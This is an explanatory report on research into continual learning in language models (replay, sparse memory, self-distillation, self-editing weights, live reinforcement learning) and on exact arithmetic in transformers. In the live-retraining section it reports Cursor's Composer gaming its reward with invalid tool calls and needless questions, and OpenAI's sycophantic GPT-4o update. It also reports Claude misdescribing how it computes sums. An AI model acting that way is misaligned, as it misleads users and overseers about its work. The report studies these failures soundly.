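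Replay means adding examples of earlier material to the new training data. In the two-weight model, examples of task A would include the error on that task in the calculation again, so training would move toward *w* = 3 and *v* = −1.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay the most widely adopted defense against forgetting. It cites work by Kotha and Liang in which replay also helped with the new task, making the new data up to 2.06 times as efficient. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) notes that even a small fraction of old material in the mix reduces forgetting effectively.

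Developers who adapt someone else's model usually don't have its original training data, but they can reduce forgetting by mixing similar data into the new training. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), this cut forgetting about threefold during adapter training. Adding a mild penalty for departing from the original model cut it more than sevenfold, and the model still learned the new task as well as before. A penalty ten times stronger almost eliminated forgetting, but the model learned slightly less. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model can also generate the substitute data itself, because its output approximates its original training text.

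Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that replay becomes harder to sustain as a model gains experience, because it has more to rehearse. Leading models also go through several stages of training, so the replayed data has to protect general knowledge, instruction following and safety behavior.

### Updating only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to store new facts in weights that old abilities don't depend on. They replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots whose contents are trainable weights. For each token, the model runs four parallel searches of the table, and each search retrieves only the few dozen slots that best match the current text.

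Some slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, and training all the slots that a new fact activates still causes forgetting. The researchers therefore gave each slot *i* a score, borrowed from document search:

score(*i*) = (share of this batch's lookups that go to *i*) × log[(*N* + 1)/(*n*ᵢ + 1)].

Here *N* is 1,000 batches of ordinary text, and *n*ᵢ is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot used by all of them scores zero, because log 1 = 0. For a slot used by only nine, the second factor is about 4.6. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots.

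In the main test, the researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, paraphrasing each fact many times to fill a training batch. They then tested the model on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all weights, by 71% with a LoRA adapter and by 11% with the sparse method, which changed 500 slots at each step. The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two.

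This is strong evidence that forgetting depends on which weights change. The sparse method forgot less even when all three methods used the same training algorithm, though part of its advantage came from a simpler algorithm that helped only the sparse method. A thousand facts is a small amount of experience, and the model had its memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models that other developers already trained, and also reports fast learning with little forgetting.

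### Learning from the model's own outputs

Another remedy is on-policy training, in which the model produces its own answers and learns from feedback on them. Reinforcement learning usually works this way. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using a 3-billion-weight model. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning barely changed scores on older abilities, while supervised training reached similar scores on the new tasks only with substantial forgetting.

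Their explanation is that many different sets of answers can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(*y*|*x*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π(*y*|*x*) is the retrained model's, then

KL = Σ π₀(*y*|*x*) log[π₀(*y*|*x*)/π(*y*|*x*)],

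where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model stops giving the answers it used to give.

One experiment tested this idea on a small network that sorted images of handwritten digits into even and odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so both "4" and "8" were right for a picture of a 4. Supervised labels could force the network to replace one right answer with another that was no better. Reinforcement learning rewarded any right answer, including the ones the network already tended to give. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot, and 71% in the language models.

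The researchers then worked out which correct labels required the least change and trained the network on those with supervised learning. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the benefit comes from staying close to the original behavior, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) adds that the model must have generated the training answers fairly recently. Training on answers it generated once, at the start, still caused severe forgetting, but generating new ones before each pass through the data reduced it.

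Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but for many tasks only examples of good work are available. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on such examples without having it copy them. The method uses two copies of the model. The teacher is given a question and an expert's answer, while the student is given only the question and generates its own response. At each token of that response, the training software compares the probabilities the two copies assign to possible next tokens and adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The software also slowly moves the teacher's weights toward the student's.

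This method resembles the context distillation behind Cartridges, except that the student learns from text it wrote itself. The model is a good enough teacher when it can see the demonstrations. On a tool-use test, it solved all of the tasks with them and 42% without them. With the demonstrations, it also stayed closer to its original behavior than a model trained to copy the expert.

The table compares the method with supervised fine-tuning on a 7-billion-weight model. Each cell gives the score on the new task, followed by the average on six tests of older abilities.

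| New task | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 / 65.5 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 / 65.5 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 / 65.5 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

When one model learned all three skills in sequence, self-distillation kept the earlier ones, while supervised training lost them. But self-distillation did not prevent all forgetting. After the science training, the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, a drop that is hard to see in the six-test average.

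The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Self-distillation reached 89% on detailed questions and 98% on questions that used the new facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. Supervised training on the same questions and answers scored 80% on both. The original model scored 91% and 100% when given the right article in its prompt, as a perfect search would provide. Self-distillation nearly matched this, at least for about 200,000 tokens of articles.

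Self-distillation takes about four times as long as supervised training. It also did worse than supervised training when the model had only 3 billion weights, because a model that small was too weak to learn much from the demonstrations. The test covered only three skills, and *iSDFT* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which forgetting increased when this kind of training continued over successive stages.

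Thinking Machines used a related method for the company assistant. The teacher was a saved copy of the model from before the new training, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains. Learning from this copy brought instruction following back to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge. A developer could alternate the two kinds of training indefinitely, but each round needs the saved copy and someone to decide when to run it.

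### Models that write their own training data

In most of these experiments, people chose the training material and how to present it. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave part of that work to the model in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. Their system, SEAL, trains a model to write material it can learn from.

The model reads a passage and writes several lists of facts that follow from it. For each list, software trains an adapter on the facts, then asks the adapted model questions about the passage without showing it the passage. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write lists like the one that led to the best score.

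A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with no training on the passage, and only 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on lists restating the passage, which the model wrote before any reinforcement learning, raised the score to 39.7%. Lists by the much larger GPT-4.1 raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the model's own lists raised it to 47.0%. These lists also worked best when the model studied 200 passages together, so it had learned a general way of restating material.

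SEAL does not solve forgetting. When the model learned one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell. The training is also slow, because testing a single list means training and questioning a new version of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. And someone has to supply questions with known answers, which a user who mentions that Acme prefers email doesn't usually do.

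### A model that edits its own weights

All of these methods change the weights through gradients, the calculated slopes that determine which way to move each weight. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) blocked gradients and let Qwen3.5-27B edit its own weights by writing code. In earlier work that they cite, a leading model had edited a much smaller one.

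A session resembles a coding task in which the model is the program to fix. It starts with a report on how the model fails at practice math problems. The model can then run Python code that reads and changes its weights. It can also test the edited version against the original on the same problems, or inspect its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. It can run code 200 times and its own weights 20 times. In the main experiment, the software tests the edit at the end on 256 problems that are unavailable during the session, and the model decides whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

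The most common failure was not finishing an answer within the limit of 16,384 tokens. The original model left about a third of its answers unfinished, and in one it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The answers it did finish were usually right, so the model looked for changes that would help it finish more of them.

In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew, either because nothing had worked in its own tests or because the final check showed almost no benefit. It submitted an edit in the other three:

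| Session | Edit | Gain in the final check | Gain on 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | Changed how one layer represents finished and unfinished answers | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | Raised the timing setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The timing setting affects how quickly certain layers lose their running record of earlier text. According to the model, losing it faster keeps long reasoning from getting stuck. The edit from session 8 raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% and cut the share of unfinished answers from 33.6% to 26.1%. The gains from sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be due to chance, but the gain from session 1 could be.

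Each of the eight sessions began with the original weights, so session 8 did not build on session 2. Fan and colleagues write that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, which is true of the scores but suggests cumulative improvement. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one, and the scores happened to come in ascending order, as three unrelated results would one time in six. The procedure did not ensure that a new edit was better than the one it replaced, because the final check compared it only with the original model. That check gave the nearly useless edit from session 1 the same score as the edit from session 8, which was the best.

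In a separate experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight table with strong noise, which reduced the model's accuracy to zero. An undamaged copy of the model, told only that some values were corrupt, then examined the damaged one. It found a weight 1,397 times the typical size for its table, and capped extreme values in that table and 19 others. Accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping the damaged table alone would have restored it to 55.0%. The undamaged copy had tested its repair only on text, but the repair also raised the damaged copy's score on six image tests from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original.

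Smaller models in the same family failed at both jobs. The model with 2 billion weights made no edits. The 4-billion version broke itself and withdrew its changes at the end, and the 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The smaller models mostly added random noise to their weights, while the largest measured where its finished and unfinished answers differed and abandoned edits that tested badly.

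The comparison between model sizes is less fair for self-improvement than for repair. When the 27-billion-parameter model used the same answer length as the smaller models, it withdrew its edit, as they did. Its successes came in sessions with shorter practice answers, which made each test quicker and allowed more of them. The smaller models had no such sessions. In the repair experiment, all four sizes worked under the same limits, and only the largest repaired its damaged copy.

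This experiment shows that a model can diagnose and correct a fault in its own weights, which until recently only people or a stronger model had done. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn from experience. The successful edits adjusted a general tendency to write for too long, and did not add facts about a customer or lessons from a past job. The reported gains from editing the undamaged model were also all in mathematics, where software can grade every answer. A model learning on the job would have to accumulate changes over many sessions without damaging earlier ones, which this experiment did not attempt.

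The model made many of the decisions here, including what to examine, what to change and when to give up. The scaffold supplied the practice problems, the grading, the test runs and a place to save the edit.

### A product that retrains on live use

At least one company has retrained a released model on what its users do. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has done this with its coding model, Composer. The company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

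Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from conversations with the current version. Cursor's software turns users' reactions into rewards, for example by checking whether they keep the model's edits or send an unhappy reply. Reinforcement learning then adjusts all the weights. The company tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Because each cycle is short, the conversations come from nearly the same version that the company is training, which keeps the training close to on-policy.

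In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. Tab, an earlier Cursor model, suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. Cursor reports that Tab's cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions, which users accepted at a 28% higher rate.

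Composer's gains are modest, but they come from real users doing real work. The model also learned unwanted habits. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer began avoiding bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed both habits and changed the rewards.

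In this system, Cursor's engineers choose which user reactions the model learns from, software collects them, and the company decides whether to release the result. The weights stay fixed between releases, as in any other product, so a programmer who corrects Composer in the morning gets the same model a minute later. By the evening, that correction is one small part of an update for everyone. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organizations, but those would learn a group's habits, and an individual's preferences would still have to be stored in notes.

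### Why developers freeze weights by choice

Training a model on users' approval can make it worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company explained that May that the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy.

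OpenAI had trained this update before releasing it, so the model was not learning live. That made the mistake easier to undo, because OpenAI could restore the earlier version. If ratings had changed the weights continuously, the model might have become slightly more flattering each day, without a sudden change for users to notice.

Safety testing also assumes that the model stays the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, users object to some refusals, and many of these users really are security professionals. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less often, even if nobody attacks it. After six months, the safety report no longer describes the assistant accurately.

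This example is hypothetical, but experiments support parts of it. The company assistant lost much of its ability to follow instructions after training on harmless documents, and a model's refusals depend on the same weights as its other behavior. Composer's unwanted questions show that live rewards can change a model's habits in ways its developer didn't intend.

Retesting every update would help, and Cursor already does this for coding ability. But some safety tests are much slower, such as those in which experts spend days trying to get a model's help with biological weapons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests re-evaluating a model once it has drifted a set distance from the tested version. The KL divergence in *RL's Razor* could measure that distance, but it predicts average scores, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites evidence that stable averages can hide large losses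 on individual examples. A model could stop refusing a dangerous request while its average score hardly changed.

Another suggestion is to keep safety behavior in fixed parts of the model and let other parts learn. Sparse memory and adapters both allow this, but freezing some weights does not guarantee the behavior, because changes elsewhere can alter the frozen part's inputs or override its outputs. Private adapters would also leave a company with a slightly different model for each user. If the company instead freezes the shared weights and stores new information in separate notes, it can test one model for everyone, although a harmful note can still make that model behave badly.

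## Exact computation: arithmetic in the weights and programs outside them

The product of two numbers never changes and is the same for every user, so a model could in principle learn to multiply during training and never need an update. Yet agents still hand long calculations to a program on an ordinary processor, mainly because the program needs less computation. There is a proven limit on what a model can compute before it writes anything down, but it does not rule out multiplication.

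### What one pass can compute

Almost all language models are transformers, networks built as a fixed stack of layers. To produce a token, a transformer runs its input through the stack once. Each layer works on all the tokens at the same time and passes its results to the next. A model with 100 layers therefore performs about 100 rounds of computation in a row per token, whether a question contains two-digit or two-hundred-digit numbers. But a computer program can repeat a loop as often as the input requires.

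Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) formalized this difference in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They assumed a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision, meaning that for an input of *n* tokens, each number inside the model has at most a few times log *n* bits. They proved that a circuit of threshold gates can reproduce anything such a transformer does in one pass. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. Longer inputs may require more gates, up to some fixed power of *n*, but the longest path from input to output stays the same length. The problems that such circuits can solve make up the class TC⁰.

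Computing with more precise numbers would not help much. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the limit holds even at precision far beyond what anyone could use in practice.

If standard conjectures in complexity theory are right, TC⁰ excludes many problems in which each step depends on the one before, such as tracking the order of five cups through a long series of swaps. It would also exclude solving systems of linear equations exactly.

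A model that writes down intermediate steps can do more. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the written steps work like a loop with a memory. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of steps:

| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | What the transformer can solve |
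|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log *n* | At most the problems a computer can solve with working memory in proportion to log *n* |
| In proportion to *n* | Any problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, those a computer can solve in a number of steps limited by a power of *n* |

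If a similar conjecture holds, a transformer cannot solve the route-finding problem in Gai and colleagues' proof in a logarithmic number of steps, but a number proportional to *n*² is enough. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It does this by writing down the machine's state and memory as it goes.

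These theorems have limited implications for trained models. The limits apply only to inputs that are long enough, and the proofs don't give the length at which a particular model would start to fail. These limits also rule out only perfect solutions, so a model could still be right on nearly every input it receives. The positive results prove that suitable weights exist, under somewhat idealized assumptions about attention, but not that training would find them.

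The TC⁰ limit does not rule out a transformer multiplying in a single pass. Complexity theorists have known since the 1980s that threshold circuits of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length.

### Multiplying two 20-digit numbers

In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Two 20-digit numbers therefore require 20 × 20 = 400 digit products. Suppose that a model gets each product right 99.9% of the time, that its errors are independent and that it never corrects one. The chance that all 400 are right is

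0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 67%.

To get all 400 products right 99% of the time, the model would need an error rate *e* of about one in 40,000, the solution to (1 − *e*)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.99. Adding up the rows takes roughly as many steps again, so at 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of a correct final answer drops to about 45%.

Writing out the steps also takes many tokens. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) used a compact format that takes 46 tokens for multiplying two 4-digit numbers, 74 for 5-digit numbers, 148 for 7-digit numbers and 246 for 9-digit numbers. The formula 3*k*² + *k* − 6, where *k* is the number of digits, fits all four figures exactly and gives 1,214 tokens for 20 digits.

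A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each weight it uses. If it uses 100 billion weights, the 1,214 tokens require about 240 trillion operations. An ordinary processor can store each 20-digit number in two 64-bit pieces and multiply the two numbers using four multiplications and a few additions. This takes a few billionths of a second, and the processor's errors are so rare that programmers ignore them.

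An agent that uses the processor still has to copy the two numbers into a line of code and, if the user wants to see the answer, copy out up to 40 more digits. Copying 80 digits is much less work than computing and adding 400 products, and each copied digit is probably less prone to error.

### Small models that learned to multiply

In 2023, the best available models couldn't reliably multiply two 3-digit numbers. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT got 55% of these products right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems.

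Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on and failed at larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it on written steps, and when they trained it far past the point where its scores stopped improving, which cost $90,000 over two runs. The models often got the first and last digits right even when the answer was wrong. Those digits depend mostly on the first and last digits of the inputs, so a model can guess them without doing the multiplication. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from training instead of learning the procedure, and argued that transformers might be inherently limited on such tasks.

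A year later, Deng and colleagues got much better results from a far smaller and older model, GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million weights. They first trained it to write out every step of a multiplication. They then kept removing a few tokens from the beginning of the written steps and retraining it, until no steps were left and the model had to give the answer immediately.

| Model | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
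|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted to write out steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, trained only on answers | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, trained to write out steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

This is a small-scale example of absorption. On 9-digit numbers, the model that wrote no steps was about as accurate as the one that wrote them all, and 11 times faster. On 11-digit numbers it couldn't absorb every step, but when it still wrote some of them out, it got over 70% of the answers right at four times the speed of writing them all.

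The tests show that a transformer's weights can hold a working method of multiplication, and that training on answers alone did not produce it. They used numbers of the same length as the training examples, so they don't address Dziri and colleagues' finding that models fail on longer numbers.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, investigated why. Call the digits of the two numbers *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on, and *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on, starting from the right. To get digit *k* of the answer, add up the products that belong in that column, plus whatever carries over from the column before:

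*ĉ*ₖ = (sum of all *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + *r*ₖ₋₁.

The last digit of *ĉ*ₖ is digit *k* of the answer, and the rest is the new carry, *r*ₖ. The middle digits are the hardest because their columns contain the most products and depend on carries from earlier columns.

A two-layer model trained to multiply 4-digit numbers from the answers alone got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole answers. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later a fourth, but it never learned the middle four. A 12-layer model stopped improving at the same point.

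With Deng and colleagues' method, the two-layer model got every answer right. Bai and colleagues found that the first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at the positions of earlier tokens, and the second layer collects the results needed for each column. They also trained a new model on answers alone, with no written steps, and added a second goal of predicting *ĉ*ₖ at each digit. It reached 99% accuracy. Two layers were therefore enough, and ordinary training had failed because of its training goal.

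That remedy works only if someone already knows the procedure and can calculate the right intermediate values for the training data, so it isn't a general solution. Size and data also seem to matter more than the 12-layer result suggests. Bai and colleagues cite MathGLM, a model with 2 billion weights that earlier researchers trained for arithmetic, which reached 95% on the same task without written steps.

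*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to how the problem is presented. When a number is written as a line of digits, products that belong in the same column come from digits far apart in the text. If the digit products are laid out in a grid instead, each step needs only neighboring cells, and a network with 321 weights can multiply by applying the same local rule repeatedly. This is good evidence that multiplication itself is simple. But a language model receives its input as a line of tokens, and in one pass it can't repeat a rule as many times as the numbers require.

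### How Claude adds 36 and 59

General-purpose models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, without anyone choosing the method. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds two-digit numbers, and published the results on the research website Transformer Circuits Thread.

For 36 + 59, the model runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer and gets about 92. The other finds the last digit from a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. This description came from explanations in its training data, not from access to the calculation.

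The same table entry also helps the model predict the end time of an astronomical observation and the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted citation year changed from 1995 to 1998. So the model has learned a piece of arithmetic that it uses in many settings.

But this method is suited to small numbers. With 20-digit numbers, a rough estimate gives only the first few digits and the table gives only the last one or two. The model would have to get the digits in between some other way, probably by writing out steps. The experiment is also a reason not to treat a model's own description of a calculation as proof that it carried out the calculation exactly.

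### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Writing out steps lets a model compute more than it can in a single pass, but each step is another chance to make a mistake. In 2025, this trade-off became the subject of a public argument about whether AI models reason at all.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that take more moves as pieces are added. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 20 take more than a million. According to Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero beyond that. The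 Apple researchers took such failures as evidence that the models' apparent thinking was partly an illusion.

One common reply was that the models had run out of room to write. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the models eventually wrote less as the puzzles grew, and suggests that they stopped early because a full solution would not fit. That could explain failures on very large puzzles, but it is a poor explanation for failures at seven disks, since a list of 127 moves is short.

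Another reply was that the models knew what to do but made mistakes while doing it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this by giving models an exact rule for a 10-disk puzzle. When the move number is written in binary, the position of the rightmost 1, counted from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third disk. The researchers also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution would not help. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve expected from many small random errors. A good fit doesn't rule out every other explanation, but a failure to understand the puzzle would not naturally produce this pattern, especially when the prompt contains the rule.

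### How errors add up over a long task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, made the same argument with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a list pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The prompt contained everything the model needed to know, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

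If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently, then the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

At 99% accuracy per step, a task can run to 69 steps before its chance of success falls to 50%. At 99.9% it can run to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,900. The last two accuracies would be hard to tell apart on a test of single steps, but the higher one allows tasks ten times as long.

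Actual models did worse than this formula predicts, because their accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B, answering without any reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50%. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals they inserted, the more new mistakes the models made. Larger models were just as susceptible, but models trained to reason before answering stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

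Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could complete in one turn. Even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. With reasoning, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

If GPT-5's error rate was constant, its result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. The multiplication example needs one in 40,000 for the digit products alone. The comparison is rough because the steps differ, but it suggests that by mid-2025 the best model was within a factor of about four of the required reliability. GPT-5 is now several releases old. Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can add the numbers in any order, or in groups, so completing 2,176 steps does not prove that it can follow that many steps when each depends on the last.

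The later evidence favors the replies on the main point in dispute. Apple's researchers were right that models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long routine procedure. But if a model follows the correct plan for dozens of moves and then slips, that doesn't show it can't reason, just as a mistake on the fortieth line of a sum doesn't show that a person can't.

### A million steps without an error

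If random slips are the problem, methods that catch them should solve it. Meyerson and colleagues tested this on a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive model that does not reason before answering.

The MAKER system makes a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contains only a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. Software then requests more replies to the same prompt until one answer is ahead of every other by *k* votes, and passes the winning position to the next call.

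In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. If the model is right with probability *p*, the vote then picks the correct answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With an error rate of one in a thousand, using a single reply per move would almost certainly produce an error within 10,000 moves. With a required lead of *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance of completing all million moves without an error is about 99.9%. The required lead grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of moves.

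MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. Most moves needed only three votes, although one needed 18 rounds. Voting cannot correct an error that most of the voters share, so the researchers had to deal with moves on which the model tended to repeat the same mistake. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around one in a thousand for shorter ones, so the software threw out any reply that was too long, along with any in the wrong format.

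The voting works because the steps are small. Sinha and colleagues also tried majority votes on whole outputs, but gained very little. A reply that has to get hundreds of steps right may almost never be fully correct, which could leave no correct answer to vote for. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of a reliable result rises exponentially with the number of steps per call.

This run settles one part of the argument over Apple's puzzles by showing that the model could carry out the moves. It solved 20 disks, although it was weaker than the models that had failed at seven or eight. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the run did not test whether the model could find it. The researchers say models usually propose the same strategy when asked, so this limitation matters less than it might seem.

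However, the exactness came from the scaffold, the software that tracked the disks' positions, compared the replies, counted the votes and rejected suspicious answers. The run also took more than three million model calls, whereas a program of about ten lines can print the same moves in roughly a second. The researchers accept this because they chose the puzzle to study reliability over many steps. For tasks that no one can reduce to a program, such as reading a million letters of complaint, step-by-step voting may be worth the extra model calls.

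### A computer compiled into the weights

Another approach is to put an exact computer inside the model. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou, Rajput and colleagues showed that this is possible in theory. They chose the weights of a small transformer so that it works like a simple processor, with instructions and data in its input, and they fed each output back in as the next input.

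In March 2026 the AI company Percepta announced a much faster version. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, reports that the company can turn any C program into tokens that a transformer correctly executes for millions of steps in seconds, without calling an outside tool. *Can LLMs Be Computers*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes the weights as an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level format that programmers can compile C and other languages into.

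The difficulty with long programs is memory. To read a stored value, ordinary attention compares the current token with every earlier one. Over a million steps, that adds up to about 500 billion comparisons. austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a blog post that set out to check the claims, explains how Percepta avoids this. Each attention head, one of the parts that do the comparing, uses only two numbers per token, so that each memory address becomes a point on a parabola. Suppose address *j* has the key (2*j*, −*j*²) and a lookup of address *i* uses the query (*i*, 1). Attention multiplies the matching entries and adds them up, which gives

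2*ij* − *j*² = *i*² − (*i* − *j*)².

This is largest when *j* = *i*, so the best match is always the right address. Because the keys are points in a plane, software can use their geometry to find the best match in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens. A million lookups then take around 20 million steps instead of 500 billion.

This result shows that transformers with the right weights can run a program for millions of steps without an error, so they are not inherently inexact. It is also consistent with the theorems, because each executed step adds to the written record and the transformer uses as many passes as the program needs.

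But Percepta's engineers compiled the interpreter into the weights instead of training the model on examples, and the result gives no evidence that ordinary training would produce it. The program's variables are in the growing sequence of tokens, which software outside the weights has to hold and feed back. A person or a model also has to write the C program. The interpreter is remarkably fast for a transformer but far slower than an ordinary processor, which carries out billions of instructions per second. It might still be useful if a model could call it in the middle of its reasoning, without waiting for a separate machine.

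### When the model writes its own program

Today's agents use a simpler method. When asked to multiply two 20-digit numbers, a model writes a line of Python and the scaffold runs it. The model has learned to decide what to compute, but the processor that does the computation is still outside it. So are the program's working memory, the Python interpreter, and the limits on the program's running time and access.

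Running a program moves the risk of error to the earlier stage of interpreting the problem and writing the code. If the model misreads a question about monthly interest as one about yearly interest, the answer will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. A mistake in the program may also affect every result, whereas slips in written arithmetic are scattered. Sinha and colleagues add that many steps in real tasks are too vague to turn into a program, such as when an agent choosing a flight has to weigh airline reviews against price and travel time. The agent can leave the sums to a tool, but it has to make such judgments itself and call the right tools in the right order over a long task.

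Code execution also makes test scores harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues point out that some commercial models that multiply long numbers correctly may be using a tool that users can't see. Testers can attribute a score to the weights alone only if they know the tool was switched off.

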